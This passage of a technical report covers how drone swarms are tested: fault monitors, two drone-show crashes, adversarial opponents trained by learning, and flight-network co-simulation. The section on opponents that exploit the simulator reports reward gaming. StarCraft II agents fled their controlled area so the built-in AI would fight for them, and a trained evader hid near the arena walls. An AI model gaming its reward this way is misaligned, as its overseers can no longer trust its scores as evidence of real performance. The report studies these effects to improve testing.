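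The three broadcasts involve six deliveries, and three of these could fail without changing where any drone goes. For example, A has the lowest bid for building 1, so it makes the right choice whichever messages it misses. If each delivery fails 10% of the time, independently of the others, at least one of the three that matter fails in 27% of rounds (1 − 0.9³), compared with none in a simulator with a perfect radio link. Sending every message twice would reduce the 27% to 3%.

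A search for this error could count the tasks that the drones' records show as taken but that no drone is carrying out, and use that count as its failure score. The simulator can calculate this because it has access to every drone's current destination, even when the drones lack this information.

### Methods of recovery

The simplest remedy for a partially failed robot is to shut it down completely. O'Keeffe and Millard describe earlier work in which a swarm did this and treated the inactive robots as obstacles. This removes the misleading signals, but the inactive robots can block the way in a narrow space. The remedy is worse for drones, because a drone that shuts down in flight falls.

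O'Keeffe and Millard tried to send robots for maintenance before they failed. Worn motors and digging tools draw more power before they slow down, so each robot monitored its own power use. It kept up to 50 recent readings, equal to five seconds of work, and went for maintenance when their median exceeded a limit. The median kept a single odd reading from triggering a false alarm. To check its sensors, each robot tested whether neighbours within 2 metres were receiving its signals. The method improved the swarm's performance and prevented robot failures in the cases tested. However, it needs warning signs before a failure, so it would not prevent a sudden one such as a snapped propeller.

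Giacomossi and colleagues proposed a broader design in August 2026 that they call fail-operational, meaning that the swarm continues its mission after a fault. Each drone carries a separate hardware monitor that rates its navigation, propulsion and communications as normal, degraded or failed. The monitor can override the software that coordinates the swarm. It makes the drone land if satellite positioning becomes too imprecise, or return to base if the drone stops receiving regular "heartbeat" messages from the swarm.

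The drone also broadcasts its ratings, which change its bids. A degraded drone makes an infinite bid for any task that needs agility, so it can never win one. For a simple job such as relaying radio messages, the design adds a fixed penalty to the degraded drone's bid. With a penalty of 50, a degraded drone 20 metres away would bid 70 and beat a healthy one 90 metres away. If a drone stops transmitting, the others remove it from their list and divide up its search area.

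The heartbeat rule could still leave the drones with conflicting records. Suppose a drone's transmitter fails but its receiver works. The others stop receiving its heartbeats and reassign its area. It still receives theirs, so it keeps searching the same area as its replacement unless another check detects the broken transmitter.

To evaluate the design, Giacomossi and colleagues traced each hazard to a safeguard, calculated failure rates and worked through one example on paper, in which a motor loses 40% of its thrust. The monitor then has to detect the fault within 50 milliseconds and limit the drone's speed within 100 milliseconds. They have not tested the design in hardware or in flight.

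Their target is less than one uncontrolled crash per drone in ten million flight hours. They assume that a flight computer fails once in 10,000 hours and that the monitor itself fails dangerously once in 100 million. If C is the share of faults that the monitor catches, the design must satisfy:

10⁻⁴ × (1 − C) + 10⁻⁸ < 10⁻⁷

This gives C > 0.9991, so the monitor may miss at most about one fault in 1,100. This bound is a design requirement and was not measured on an existing monitor.

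The calculation leaves out a second fault during the flight home. The paper puts the chance of one at up to 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ for a ten-minute return and calls this smaller than the target, but it is 170 times the target. This chance must be multiplied by the rate of first faults before it can be compared with the target. If a drone has one detected fault in 10,000 hours, the result is 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is small enough to ignore. If detected faults occur more often than about once every 170 hours, second faults alone would exceed the target. The calculation also treats faults in one drone at a time, so it does not cover a disturbance that hits many drones together.

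### The Vivid Sydney drone show

Such a disturbance seems to have affected a drone show at the Vivid Sydney festival on 25 May 2026. About 1,000 drones were due to fly over Cockle Bay, and 89 came down during the 7.30 pm show. According to Inavate's *Vivid Sydney drone show suspended after technical fault sends drones into harbour* (2026), 83 fell into the water and six landed on a boardwalk. Nobody was injured.

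The operator, Skymagic, blamed an unforeseen change in the radio environment after take-off. It told SBS News (*The 'anomaly' that derailed Vivid Sydney's biggest-ever drone show*) that the change made the drones' positions less accurate and that some began automatic emergency landings. Others reached the geofence, a virtual boundary around the show, where they shut down and fell into the water. Skymagic said the problem had not appeared in testing, rehearsal or the checks immediately before take-off. It also said the interference was not deliberate (DroneXL, 2026).

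This explanation comes only from the operator. Australia's transport accident investigator, the ATSB (2026), opened an inquiry that it expected to complete in the last quarter of 2026. Without its findings, nobody outside the company has established what changed in the radio environment or why most of the drones stayed in the air.

During the event, the same disturbance apparently affected many drones separately, and each followed its own emergency procedure. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and spare drones offer little protection against it because the disturbance can disable them too. *Earth-Bound* (Nelson, 2026) calls the event a "cascading failure", but Skymagic's account does not describe one drone's fault causing others to fail.

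The common cause is better documented for an earlier show, held in Melbourne in 2023. ATSB's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025) reports that the show lost 427 of its 500 drones. The wind in the show area was more than twice the drones' limit of 15.6 knots. The ground station displayed the wind speed, but the pilot did not know that it did, and the software gave no warning.

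The Melbourne crew had tested ten drones the night before, but strong wind limited the test to a short hover at 10 metres. Before the show they measured wind only at ground level, where readings reached 14 knots, and neither check covered the conditions that brought the swarm down.

The Melbourne drones also hit one another. Some were meant to fly only about 1.5 metres apart, and they had no sensors for avoiding each other. After the pilot ordered the swarm to hold position, some drones hovered, some tried to return, some tried to land where they were, and seven still tried to continue the show. A fault can therefore spread through collisions, or put neighbouring drones into conflicting modes, even when the drones do not coordinate.

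Neither show tested coordination between drones. Show drones do not bid for tasks, follow their neighbours or turn back for a straggler, so they cannot produce an anchor or a lost bid, and their losses cannot be used to estimate a failure rate for swarms that coordinate. Coordination might have helped at Vivid if the drones had been able to sense and avoid a neighbour that drifted off course. It might also have made matters worse, because a drone in a flock broadcasts its position to the others. A false position can then misdirect the others too, as in the GPS cascade described earlier, whereas in a show it misdirects only the drone that has it.

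A fault-injection experiment could test which effect is stronger by giving many drones inaccurate positions at once and letting them react to one another. Zhu's system-wide outages come closest to this, but they removed information from the robots rather than giving them false information.

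## Experiments with opponents that adapt to the swarm

Unlike a broken motor, an opponent can react to what the swarm does. In an adaptive test, a program trains a simulated opponent to make the swarm fail and records how the opponent succeeds. The opponent's value as a testing tool depends on whether the failures it finds could also happen outside the simulator.

### Why scripted opponents hide weaknesses

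Suppose three drones have to keep an intruding drone in view, and engineers test them only against an intruder that flies straight. Following it closely works every time. If the intruder turned sharply, all three drones might cut the same corner and collide, but tests with straight flights would not reveal this at any speed or height.

Most of the search tools described earlier vary a scenario's parameters, such as the wind or an extra drone's starting point. An adaptive search varies the opponent's policy, the rule it uses to choose each action from what it currently observes. An opponent with five possible actions at each of 100 time steps has about 10⁷⁰ possible sequences of actions, far too many to script. RSFuzz also moves its disturbing drone during a mission, but unlike an adaptive opponent, it doesn't use what it learned in earlier missions. In many experiments with adaptive opponents,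 the swarm learns too.

A weak opponent can also leave a learning swarm unprepared. In *Co-Evolving Complexity* (2025), a team of defenders trained for 500 episodes against an attacker that acted at random. The defenders hardly improved, and their few cooperative moves looked mostly accidental.

Military analysts have long used red teams, people who play the enemy to expose flaws in a plan. In *Red teaming with coevolution*, Hingston and Preuss proposed an algorithm to help them by developing strong strategies together with dangerous counter-strategies. *Are You REDy?* describes GhostPlay, a defence simulation in which the enemy forces learn their tactics instead of following a script.

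### Two ways to train an opponent

In co-evolution, a program develops a population of behaviours for each side and scores each population against the other. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites* (Anne, Syrkis and colleagues, 2025) applied this to a simulated battle between two groups of 160 units. Each unit sees only its surroundings and all units on one side follow the same rules, so they resemble a swarm, although they are not drones.

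Their program, GAME, starts with 100 random sets of rules for the blue side and holds them fixed while it develops rules for the red side. It picks a blue opponent, alters or combines red rules it has kept, and runs a battle. Red's score is the damage it does to blue. The program keeps the new rules if they score higher than earlier rules that behave similarly, or if they behave differently enough from all the others. After 100,000 battles, it selects 100 strong and varied sets of red rules, freezes them and develops new blue rules against them. A full run has 20 such rounds, or two million battles.

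In multi-agent reinforcement learning, the opponent learns by trial and error. To test a finished swarm, engineers freeze its software and give the opponent a neural network that turns observations into actions. The opponent gains or loses points in each simulated mission. After each batch of missions, a learning algorithm adjusts the network to make the actions that led to more points more likely.

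Once the opponent stops improving, engineers can measure how often it makes the swarm fail. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this success rate to estimate how exploitable a trained policy is. The true figure may be higher, because a different or longer-trained opponent might succeed more often. If the opponent succeeds, engineers can freeze it and retrain the swarm against it, then freeze the swarm and train the opponent again.

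### Why the search can go round in circles

The table shows an invented contest between the three drones and the intruder. A score of +1 means the swarm succeeds, −1 means it fails, and 0 means neither side gains an advantage.

| Swarm's tactic | Intruder flies straight | Intruder turns sharply | Intruder hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chase closely | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Hang back | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Spread out | −1 | 0 | +1 |

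Suppose each side always adopts the best reply to the other's latest tactic. The swarm chases, so the intruder learns to turn. The swarm then hangs back, so the intruder hides. The swarm spreads out, the intruder returns to flying straight, and the swarm chases again. Each change helps the side that made it, so both sides seem to be improving, but after six changes they are back to their original tactics.

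An archive of past opponents can break the cycle. Suppose the search tries a fourth tactic, in which the drones chase but keep a fixed spacing. It scores +1 against straight flight and 0 against the other two. If the latest intruder hides, a search that tests tactics against only that intruder will select spreading out, which scores +1. Against an archive of all three intruders, each of the old tactics averages 0, while the new one averages 0.33 and never fails.

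*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in Core War, a game in which small programs try to crash one another inside a simulated computer. When each new program had to beat the last ten champions instead of only the latest one, rock-paper-scissors cycles fell by 77%. *PoolFlip* (2025) found a similar advantage in a computer-security game. Defenders that trained against a mixture of opponents earned average rewards of about 27 to 31, compared with 23.2 for those that faced one new opponent after another.

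Drones can also lose the ability to beat old opponents. In *AgilePE*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained one simulated drone to keep a second in view and the second to escape, using 2,048 arenas at once. At first, each drone faced only the latest version of the other. A simple scripted pursuer kept the evader in view only 6% of the time after 10,000 training steps, but 50% after 30,000. By the end of training, the learned pursuer kept the evader in view more than 90% of the time, and the evader had stopped learning effective ways to escape.

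Tang's team then added archives of opponents. When the program drew opponents evenly from the archive, the scripted pursuer saw the later evaders only 3–5% of the time. When the program favoured the hardest opponents, this figure rose to 58%, then fell to 30% in the last round. (The paper's text and table labels conflict about which drone was scripted, but this reading fits its definitions.) A swarm that trains mainly against difficult opponents may become vulnerable to simple ones, so engineers should keep the scripted opponents in the final tests.

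### Three drones against one

*Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gavin and Bronz, 2026) provides the clearest comparison of scripted and adaptive opponents for a team of drones. In its simulation, three drones carrying nets have 10 seconds to catch a fourth, equally agile drone. The evader gains 0.04 points for every time step it survives and loses 10 if caught or 30 if it crashes.

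Both sides keep archives. Each side trains against the latest opponent in half its missions and against past ones in the other half, facing the hardest past opponents most often. If the pursuers score x (from 0 to 1) against an old evader, the program gives that evader a weight of (1 − x)². In an archive of three evaders against which the pursuers score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.81, so the program picks them in about 1%, 23% and 76% of the missions against past evaders.

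Gavin and Bronz report that training took about five and a half hours on one desktop computer for ten billion simulated steps, but at the processing speed they report, it would take closer to eight. They then ran 10,000 missions for each pairing of pursuers and evader. The table compares pursuers from three kinds of training against the scripted evader and against the evader trained with an archive. In the table, a crash means that a pursuer crashed and the evader did not.

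| Pursuers' training opponents | Scripted evader: caught | Scripted evader: pursuer crashed | Archive-trained evader: caught | Archive-trained evader: pursuer crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One scripted evader | 65.2% | 11.9% | 3.5% | 84.3% |
| Latest learned evader | 69.3% | 9.0% | 22.5% | 32.1% |
| Latest and past evaders | 88.1% | 4.1% | 88.4% | 7.7% |

Tests against the scripted evader alone would have given the first two teams similar results and would not have shown how badly both did against a better opponent. The trained evader earned no points for making pursuers crash, so the crashes were a side effect of its attempts to escape. It had not trained against either team, and an evader that had might have done even more damage.

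The crash figures do not show how many failures were emergent. They combine collisions between pursuers with cases in which one drone hit the ground or left the arena, which could happen with a single pursuer. To distinguish the two kinds of failure, Gavin and Bronz would need to count the collisions separately or repeat the test with one pursuer.

The third team also caught between 77% and 93% of the other learned evaders, so it had learned more than how to beat the evader it trained with. The comparison did not include a new evader trained against the finished team, which would be a harder test.

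At the larger scale of GAME's battles, Anne and colleagues saw a clear arms race in one of three runs. As more red rules targeted blue's weakest archers, more blue rules healed them. The team also compared co-evolution with one-sided search, which uses fixed opponents, in a card game and a contest between soft robots. In the card game, co-evolution found better solutions in seven of ten comparisons, and the other three showed no significant difference. In the robot contest, co-evolution also found better solutions, but one-sided search found a slightly wider range of behaviour. Engineers who want to find many kinds of failure may therefore need both methods.

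### Opponents that exploit the simulator

A learning program gets its reward in whatever way the simulator allows. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts an early experiment in which teams learned to fight small battles in the video game StarCraft II. Their scores rose as the researchers had hoped, but the teams had learned to run out of the area where the researchers' software controlled them. The game's built-in program, which was fairly competent, then took over and fought for them. The researchers discovered this only by looking at how the teams behaved.

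Gavin and Bronz had a similar problem with the walls of their arena. The evader learned to fly close to them because the pursuers avoided leaving the arena. The team added a buffer zone along each wall that penalised only the evader, which pushed it back towards the centre. The pursuers then learned to drive the evader towards the edge of that zone and wait for it to turn back. The buffer zone stopped the evader from staying near the walls but gave the pursuers an advantage they would not have in open sky, so their 88% catch rate may overstate how often they would succeed in real flight.

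Repeating the contest under changed conditions can expose some of these tricks. Anne and colleagues replayed the battles from one run with different random numbers. Individual scores shifted, but the ranking of the rules stayed almost the same, with a correlation of 0.96. The best rules therefore did not depend on one lucky sequence of random events, though they could still depend on a flaw in the simulator, which was the same both times.

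Real flights are a stronger check than simulation. Tang and colleagues varied the simulated motor delays and thrust during training, then ran the trained policies on real quadcopters without further adjustment. Two of the evader's manoeuvres also worked in these flights, which shows that they are physically possible. However, the team did not report how often the manoeuvres succeeded, and an external camera system supplied the drones' positions.

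### Keeping the opponent plausible

An opponent can also win by having abilities that no real aircraft has. One version of RSFuzz's disturbing drone, for example, could jump to a new position. Gavin and Bronz gave their evader the same flight limits as the pursuers and a heavy penalty for crashing, but it always knew every pursuer's exact position and speed. A real drone would have to detect the pursuers first and would probably escape less often. The pursuers had perfect information too, so the simulation may overstate or understate how often they would succeed in reality.

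Engineers can test how much a failure depends on such assumptions by reducing the opponent's abilities in steps. If the swarm still fails against a slower opponent with less accurate information, the failure is more likely to matter in practice.

An adversary that plays a member of the swarm and is rewarded for the team's failure can simply refuse to do its own job, which reveals nothing about the other drones. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) limits such adversaries to behaviour that would make sense with at least one possible partner. In tests that included a cooperative cooking game, the method prevented this self-sabotage and still found real weaknesses in trained agents.

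### Many opponents, one weakness

Like other searches, an adaptive one can keep finding the same flaw, even with hundreds of different opponents. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (Anne, Turati and colleagues, 2026) measured this by finding the smallest group of opposing teams that could beat every team in a set at least once. In a game with two pursuers and two evaders, a single evader team was typically enough to beat all the pursuer teams that the original version of GAME had selected, which means that the pursuer teams shared a weakness even though they looked varied.

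The new version runs a tournament and selects opponents that produce different rankings of the other side. This raised the typical number of evader teams needed from one to between one and two, but the number for sets of evaders stayed at three. Because the improvement was small, engineers still need to group failures by cause, as Jung and colleagues did.

Fixing one weakness may also leave similar ones in place. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained adversaries that beat simulated humanoid robots with movements that looked random and uncoordinated. Retraining a robot protected it against one adversary, but the same method could then find another that beat it. Such adversaries can be extremely specialised. *SUB-PLAY* (2024) cites adversaries that beat superhuman Go programs in over 77% of games but lose to human amateurs. An opponent that beats a particular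 swarm therefore reveals a weakness in that swarm, but may not be strong in general.

### Coordination failures without an opponent

Adaptive opponents can also draw attention away from failures that the swarm causes by itself. In *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026) look for starting positions from which trained agents fail to cooperate even when nothing disturbs them. Each agent estimates the total reward that will follow from its best action. The agents share one reward, so their estimates should roughly agree. The method, DisQ, runs a full simulation from a starting position only if the estimates disagree, for example if one agent estimates 100 and another 20.

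In four benchmark games, DisQ found more failures than random or genetic search in most configurations tested. It cannot detect a disagreement that develops later in a mission, and it counts any unusually low reward as a failure, even when a single agent caused it.

DisQ needs agents that have learned such estimates, so it would not work on the hand-written flocking rules described earlier. It also does not test what happens when agents disagree because a message arrived late. Gavin and Bronz's experiment does not test this either, because every pursuer always had its teammates' exact, current positions.

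## Tests of how communications modelling changes the result

Many swarm experiments give every drone perfect information because robot simulators and network simulators developed separately. In *5G-NetBotSim*, Golmohammadi, Garuda and colleagues (2026) point out that robot simulators model movement in detail but often treat the radio as an ideal link or a simple delay. Network simulators model the radio in detail but oversimplify movement. *Hybrid MAC Protocol with Integrated Multi-Layered Security for Resource-Constrained UAV Swarm Communications* (2025) models the radios of up to 100 drones in detail, but each drone flies from one random point to the next. Lost messages don't affect where the drones fly, so the simulation cannot show a radio problem causing a collision.

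### Four levels of radio model

The simplest communications model is a perfect link, which delivers every message instantly. A simulation that uses it can still produce the crossing deadlock and the false-GPS cascade described earlier.

A fixed-range model delivers every message between drones within a set distance and none beyond it. ARGoS, a simulator built for robot swarms, works this way. *Bio-inspired Integrated Networking and Control for Large-Scale Swarm* (2025) sets communication distances of 200 and 1,000 metres for simulated swarms of 520 to 1,000 drones. In such a model, a swarm can split when its members drift out of range, but a concrete building between two drones doesn't block their messages.

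Other models drop or delay messages at random. Horaira's hardest setting combined random loss with a short fixed range, so the network could break into disconnected groups. Random loss and delay can cause lost bids and growing oscillations. But if the loss rate is the same everywhere, the simulated drones never lose contact behind a building or overload their own radio channel.

A full network simulation calculates how distance and obstacles weaken each signal and how radios take turns on a shared channel. *ROS-NetSim* (Calvo-Fullana, Mox and colleagues, 2021) simulated two drones patrolling among buildings in an area of about 180 by 120 metres. One drone sent the other as much data as it could over Wi-Fi. The rate was about 8 megabits per second when the drones were in clear view of each other, 1 or 2 when buildings were in the way, and almost zero when they were also more than 100 metres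 apart. Delays rose at the same moments because the radios had to resend failed messages. A model that picks loss and delay independently would not reproduce this correlation.

Baidya, Shaikh and Levorato (2018), in *FlyNetSim*, measured how sharing a channel affects the delay of control messages. A message took about 0.24 milliseconds to reach a hovering drone when nothing else was transmitting. The average rose to 4.20 milliseconds with five other devices each sending 10 megabits per second, and to 7.06 with ten. These averages are still short, but the delay also varied more.

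A missed message can matter even when the average delay is short. In *Control-Certified Wireless Resource Allocation for Digital-Twin-Enabled UAV Swarms* (2026), 50 simulated drones inspect a building at 15 metres per second, with a control cycle of 250 milliseconds and a safety distance of 10 metres. Two drones flying straight at each other at that speed get 7.5 metres closer each cycle. If one update fails, they get 15 metres closer between successful updates, which is more than the safety distance.

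| Radio model | Failures it can produce | Failures it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect link | Deadlock, cascades from false data | Anything caused by late or lost messages |
| Fixed range | Swarm splits as drones drift apart | Splits behind obstacles, overload |
| Random loss and delay | Lost bids, oscillation, conflicting plans | Outages that depend on position or traffic |
| Full network simulation | All of these, plus splits behind obstacles and overload | Effects of terrain, interference or hardware that the model leaves out |

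### How co-simulation works

Co-simulation means running a flight simulator and a network simulator in sync. This is difficult because the two advance time differently. A flight simulator moves in equal time steps, while a network simulator jumps from one event to the next, such as the start or end of a transmission. According to *DANCERS* (Balaguer, Simonin and colleagues, 2025), flight simulators need steps of about 4 to 10 milliseconds and network simulators need 1 millisecond or less. Running the flight simulator at the network simulator's step size would add a lot of computation for little extra accuracy.

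DANCERS lets each simulator take steps of its own length and joins them at the end of a longer period, called an iteration:

Δ = Nphy · δphy = Nnet · δnet

Here Δ is the length of the iteration, δphy and δnet are the lengths of the flight and network steps, and Nphy and Nnet are the numbers of steps. With a 20-millisecond iteration, 5-millisecond flight steps and 1-millisecond network steps, the flight simulator takes 4 steps and the network simulator 20. The two simulators run in parallel from the same starting positions, and whichever finishes first waits for the other. They then exchange information, including the drones' new positions, and start the next iteration.

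Between exchanges, the network simulator uses slightly old positions. This hardly affects the radio signal, because a drone flying at 5 metres per second moves only 10 centimetres in a 20-millisecond iteration. The timing of messages can be a bigger problem. Suppose a drone sends a message 3 milliseconds into an iteration, and the simulated radio needs 2 milliseconds to deliver it. If the simulators exchange messages only at the end of each iteration, the network simulator receives this one at 20 milliseconds and delivers it at 22. The other drone's software gets it at the next exchange, at 40 milliseconds, so the message takes 37 milliseconds instead of 2.

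An iteration of 5 milliseconds would cut the 37 milliseconds to 7, but the simulators would have to exchange information four times as often. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the swarm. The drones in the earlier spacing example could tolerate a delay of more than 700 milliseconds, so an extra 35 would do little harm. But if a planner needs its neighbours' latest paths, an extra 35 milliseconds can determine whether two drones detect a conflict.

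### Four ways of keeping two simulators in step

FlyNetSim connects the drone autopilot ArduPilot to ns-3, a widely used network simulator, and ties both simulators to real time. It stamps each message with the time it enters the network. If the simulated journey takes 5 milliseconds but ns-3 finishes the calculation in 2, FlyNetSim holds the message for another 3. If ns-3 falls behind, the drones would fly on for too long before receiving the message, so Baidya and colleagues propose freezing them until ns-3 catches up. FlyNetSim cannot run faster than real time, as Balaguer and colleagues note, so a large search would be slow.

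CORNET (Acharya, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2020) follows the flight simulator's clock. If ns-3 delivers a message after the current cycle has ended, CORNET discards it and counts it as lost. Acharya's team argue that real robots can't wait indefinitely for a message either. But a drone that receives nothing may slow down or treat its neighbour as missing, whereas one that receives an old position may steer by it. By discarding late messages, CORNET removes some of the stale information that causes oscillation.

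The method also relies on ns-3 being faster than the flight simulator. When Balaguer's team paired ns-3 with Robotsim, a simple flight simulator, they found that ns-3 became the slower of the two as the swarm grew.

In ROS-NetSim, both simulators advance by a fixed time window and then wait for each other. It doesn't matter which one is faster, but the window's length limits how precisely the system can represent a delay. The patrol simulation used a window of 1 millisecond. ROS-NetSim also intercepts messages from the robots' own software, so engineers can test that software without rewriting it.

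*SynchroSim* (Dey, Hossain and colleagues, 2022) changes the length of the window according to the difference in speed between the sender and the receiver. The paper reports about 11% less message loss and 10% less delay than with a fixed 1-millisecond window. In one test, with two ground robots 100 metres apart in clear view of each other, changing the window by 0.1 milliseconds increased the amount of information received by almost 20%.

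Dey's team present this as better communication, but it also gives reason to doubt the simulator's loss figures. The window is a setting in the software that joins the two programs, and real radios have no such setting. If a small change to the window alters the loss rate, part of the reported loss comes from the simulation method. The lower loss rate is more accurate only if real radios in the same place also lose fewer messages.

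| Co-simulator | What sets the pace | If the network simulator is slow | Main risk for a failure search |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlyNetSim | Real time | The drones freeze | Too few runs |
| CORNET | The flight simulator | Late messages count as lost | Stale information disappears |
| ROS-NetSim | A fixed window | The flight simulator waits | A long window distorts delays |
| SynchroSim | A window that varies with speed | The flight simulator waits | The loss rate depends on the window |

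### Four drones and an obstacle

Balaguer and colleagues used DANCERS to show that the radio model can change a swarm's behaviour. Four simulated drones flew towards a very distant target with a large arrow-shaped obstacle in the way. They ran the PX4 autopilot in Gazebo, a detailed robot simulator, with simulated laser scanners and perfect knowledge of their own positions. Each drone steered by a flocking algorithm that needed its neighbours' positions and velocities, which the drones broadcast over Wi-Fi. If a drone received nothing from a neighbour for two seconds, it ignored that neighbour.

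In the version with a realistic network, ns-3 calculated which messages got through. At the obstacle, the drones split into two groups, one on each side. The obstacle blocked most of the messages between the groups, so after two seconds each group stopped tracking the other and continued alone. Once past the obstacle, the groups regained contact and reunited.

The other version used Gazebo without a network simulator, so messages arrived almost instantly and very few were lost. The drones again divided at the obstacle, but they could still receive one another's messages through it. The flocking rule kept pulling the groups together until one group turned back and joined the other, and all four drones flew round the same side.

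Neither version ended in a collision, and which result counts as a failure depends on the mission. If the drones must stay together, for example to relay messages, the failure appears only with the realistic network. If the swarm is short of battery power, the failure is the unnecessary detour, which appears only with perfect communication. An unrealistic radio model can therefore create false alarms as well as hide problems.

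Random message loss would probably not have produced the split. If the drones broadcast ten times a second, a drone stops tracking its neighbour only after about 20 messages in a row have failed. If each message independently has a 50% chance of failing, the chance that a given 20 all fail is about one in a million, but an obstacle can block all 20.

The experiment is a demonstration and does not show how often swarms split, because Balaguer's team designed the obstacle to make the effect obvious and presents one set of flight paths for each radio model. They did not repeat the test with real drones, although they expect an obstacle of this size to block real radio signals too.

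### The cost of a realistic network

DANCERS ran faster than real time only with fewer than about 20 robots, on a laptop with a 20-thread processor. This was true of all three flight simulators the team tried, from the simple Robotsim to the detailed Gazebo. With Gazebo, each drone needs its own copy of the autopilot software, and large swarms used nearly all of the laptop's processing power.

Synchronizing the simulators also takes time. Balaguer and colleagues define this overhead as the total computing time minus the slower simulator's time. It averaged 21% of the total with Gazebo, 32 robots and 10-millisecond iterations. With more robots or shorter iterations, the share stayed near 20%, although the overhead rose in absolute terms.

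These speeds limit how many situations a search can cover. At real-time speed, 2,000 missions of 100 seconds each take about 56 hours on one machine. The three million failure-free runs needed to put an upper bound of one in a million on a failure rate would take nine and a half years. Engineers can reduce the time by using many computers or simplifying the flight model. Baidya's team simulated up to 70 drones on a laptop with FlyNetSim, which has no full physics engine.

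Engineers could also search with a fast radio model and repeat the most dangerous runs in a full network simulation. This would remove false alarms but would miss failures that the fast model never produces. Even a fast model could check whether a wall lies between two drones, because that takes only simple geometry. In the DANCERS experiment, that check would probably have been enough to produce the split. It would not reveal an overloaded channel, because overload depends on how much all the drones are transmitting.

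### MADER and the effect of delay

*MADER* (Tordesillas and How, 2020), a path planner for drones, shows what can happen when a design assumes perfect communication. Each drone repeatedly plans a path and broadcasts it. The drones don't take turns, so one may announce a new path while another is still planning. To handle this, a drone first plans around the paths it already knows, then checks its plan against any that arrived during the planning. Finally, it rechecks whether any more arrived during that check, and starts again if so. It keeps flying its old path until a new one passes both checks.

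Tordesillas and How proved that this prevents collisions between drones, assuming that messages arrive without delay and that no two drones commit at exactly the same moment. In five simulated runs, eight drones with a radius of 15 centimetres swapped places in a square 8 metres wide. Their centres stayed at least about 47 centimetres apart, and the drones would have touched at 30.

A small delay in messages invalidates the proof. Suppose drone A commits to a path, and drone B finishes its recheck 10 milliseconds later. If A's message takes 50 milliseconds to arrive, B doesn't yet know about A's new path and may commit to one that crosses it, even though both drones have followed the rules.

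In *Robust MADER*, Kondo, Tordesillas and colleagues (2022) compared the planner with a new version designed to tolerate delay. They simulated ten drones swapping places across a circle 20 metres wide, added a fixed delay to every message, and ran 100 simulations for each delay. Kondo, Figueroa and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison in a longer paper with the same title. The table gives the percentage of simulations with a collision.

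| Added delay | MADER, 2022 | MADER, 2023 | Robust MADER, both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 15% | 5% | 0% |
| 50 ms | 38% | 8% | 0% |
| 100 ms | 42% | 13% | 0% |

In the 2023 tests, MADER's collision rate rose to 28% with an added delay of 200 milliseconds and 30% with 300, while Robust MADER still had no collisions. MADER collided even without added delay because the computer could not pass messages between the simulated drones instantly.

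The two sets of MADER results differ far too much to be due to chance, especially the 38% and 8% at 50 milliseconds. Kondo's team attribute the difference to better-tuned settings, improved code for adding delays, and randomness in the planners. The two studies also used different computers. Delay made MADER less safe in both studies, but neither figure is a reliable estimate of how often it would fail elsewhere.

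Delay also led to potential collisions in real flights. Six drones running MADER made five laboratory flights of about a minute each, exchanging their plans through a Wi-Fi router. Their messages took much longer to arrive than in the simulations without added delay. A separate safety system detected seven potential collisions and steered the drones apart. Five similar flights with Robust MADER produced no conflicts.

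Robust MADER replaces the short recheck with a longer "delay check". A drone broadcasts its new path as a proposal but keeps flying the old one, and its neighbours avoid both. During a set waiting period, the drone keeps comparing the proposal with incoming messages. If it finds a conflict, it drops the proposal. If not, it commits to the new path and announces the commitment. The 2023 paper proves that this prevents collisions if the wait is at least as long as the longest message delay.

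In one of the real flights, two drones proposed conflicting paths 10 milliseconds apart, so neither received the other's proposal in time to plan around it. Both found the conflict during the delay check, dropped their proposals and avoided each other.

### What a fixed delay leaves out

Later flights showed that an average delay can be misleading. When Kondo and colleagues let the drones communicate directly instead of through a router, messages took 49.8 milliseconds on average but up to 483. The drones waited 50 milliseconds in their delay check, which would always have been long enough in a simulator that delayed every message by exactly 49.8 milliseconds. In the real flights, the wait was too short about 25% of the time, and the proof did not apply in those cases.

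Even so, none of the 17 real flights with Robust MADER ended in a collision. One reason may be that only one of the two drones has to notice a conflict. If each drone's message is late a quarter of the time, independently of the other's, both are late only about 6% of the time. But with only 17 flights, the true collision rate could be as high as about 16% per flight.

The extra safety makes the drones slower. In the 2022 simulations with 100 milliseconds of added delay, Robust MADER took an average of 10.35 seconds to complete the swap, compared with 6.26 for MADER. In the 2023 tests, Robust MADER deadlocked in 1% of simulations at the two shortest delays, while MADER had no deadlocks in the same simulations. Real drones also deadlocked at the end of one flight. As with the avoidance rules discussed earlier, preventing collisions made the drones more likely to get stuck.

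Robust MADER also does not handle messages that never arrive. In three of the real flights, a hardware fault prevented one of the six drones from broadcasting its path. That drone still received the others' paths and kept clear of them, so no collision occurred. If two drones had lost contact in both directions, neither could have relied on the other to notice a conflict. Tests that only delay messages would not reveal this problem.

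Delay affects some planners more than others. Drones using EDG-Team, which sometimes plans for a group of drones together, collided in at most 1% of the 2023 simulations, even with a delay of 300 milliseconds. The only way to find out whether a particular swarm needs a detailed radio model is to vary the simulated radio and see whether the swarm's behaviour changes.

### How to validate a radio model

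To check DANCERS, a co-simulator that connects a flight simulator to the network simulator ns-3, Balaguer's team ran a mission in which the network had no influence on the drones' flight. They then ran the two simulators separately. The drones' positions and the messages' arrival times were exactly the same as in the combined run. This shows that connecting the simulators introduced no errors in that test, but it doesn't show that real radios behave as ns-3 predicts.

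Acharya and colleagues compared CORNET with a real radio by measuring the delay of messages to a drone as it flew away from a Wi-Fi access point, then simulating the same flight. The delay increased with distance in both cases, but the simulated and measured values differed greatly at longer distances. The team attributed the difference to an overly simple model of how the signal travels. A radio model that engineers have checked only at short range may therefore be wrong at the distances where drones start to lose contact.

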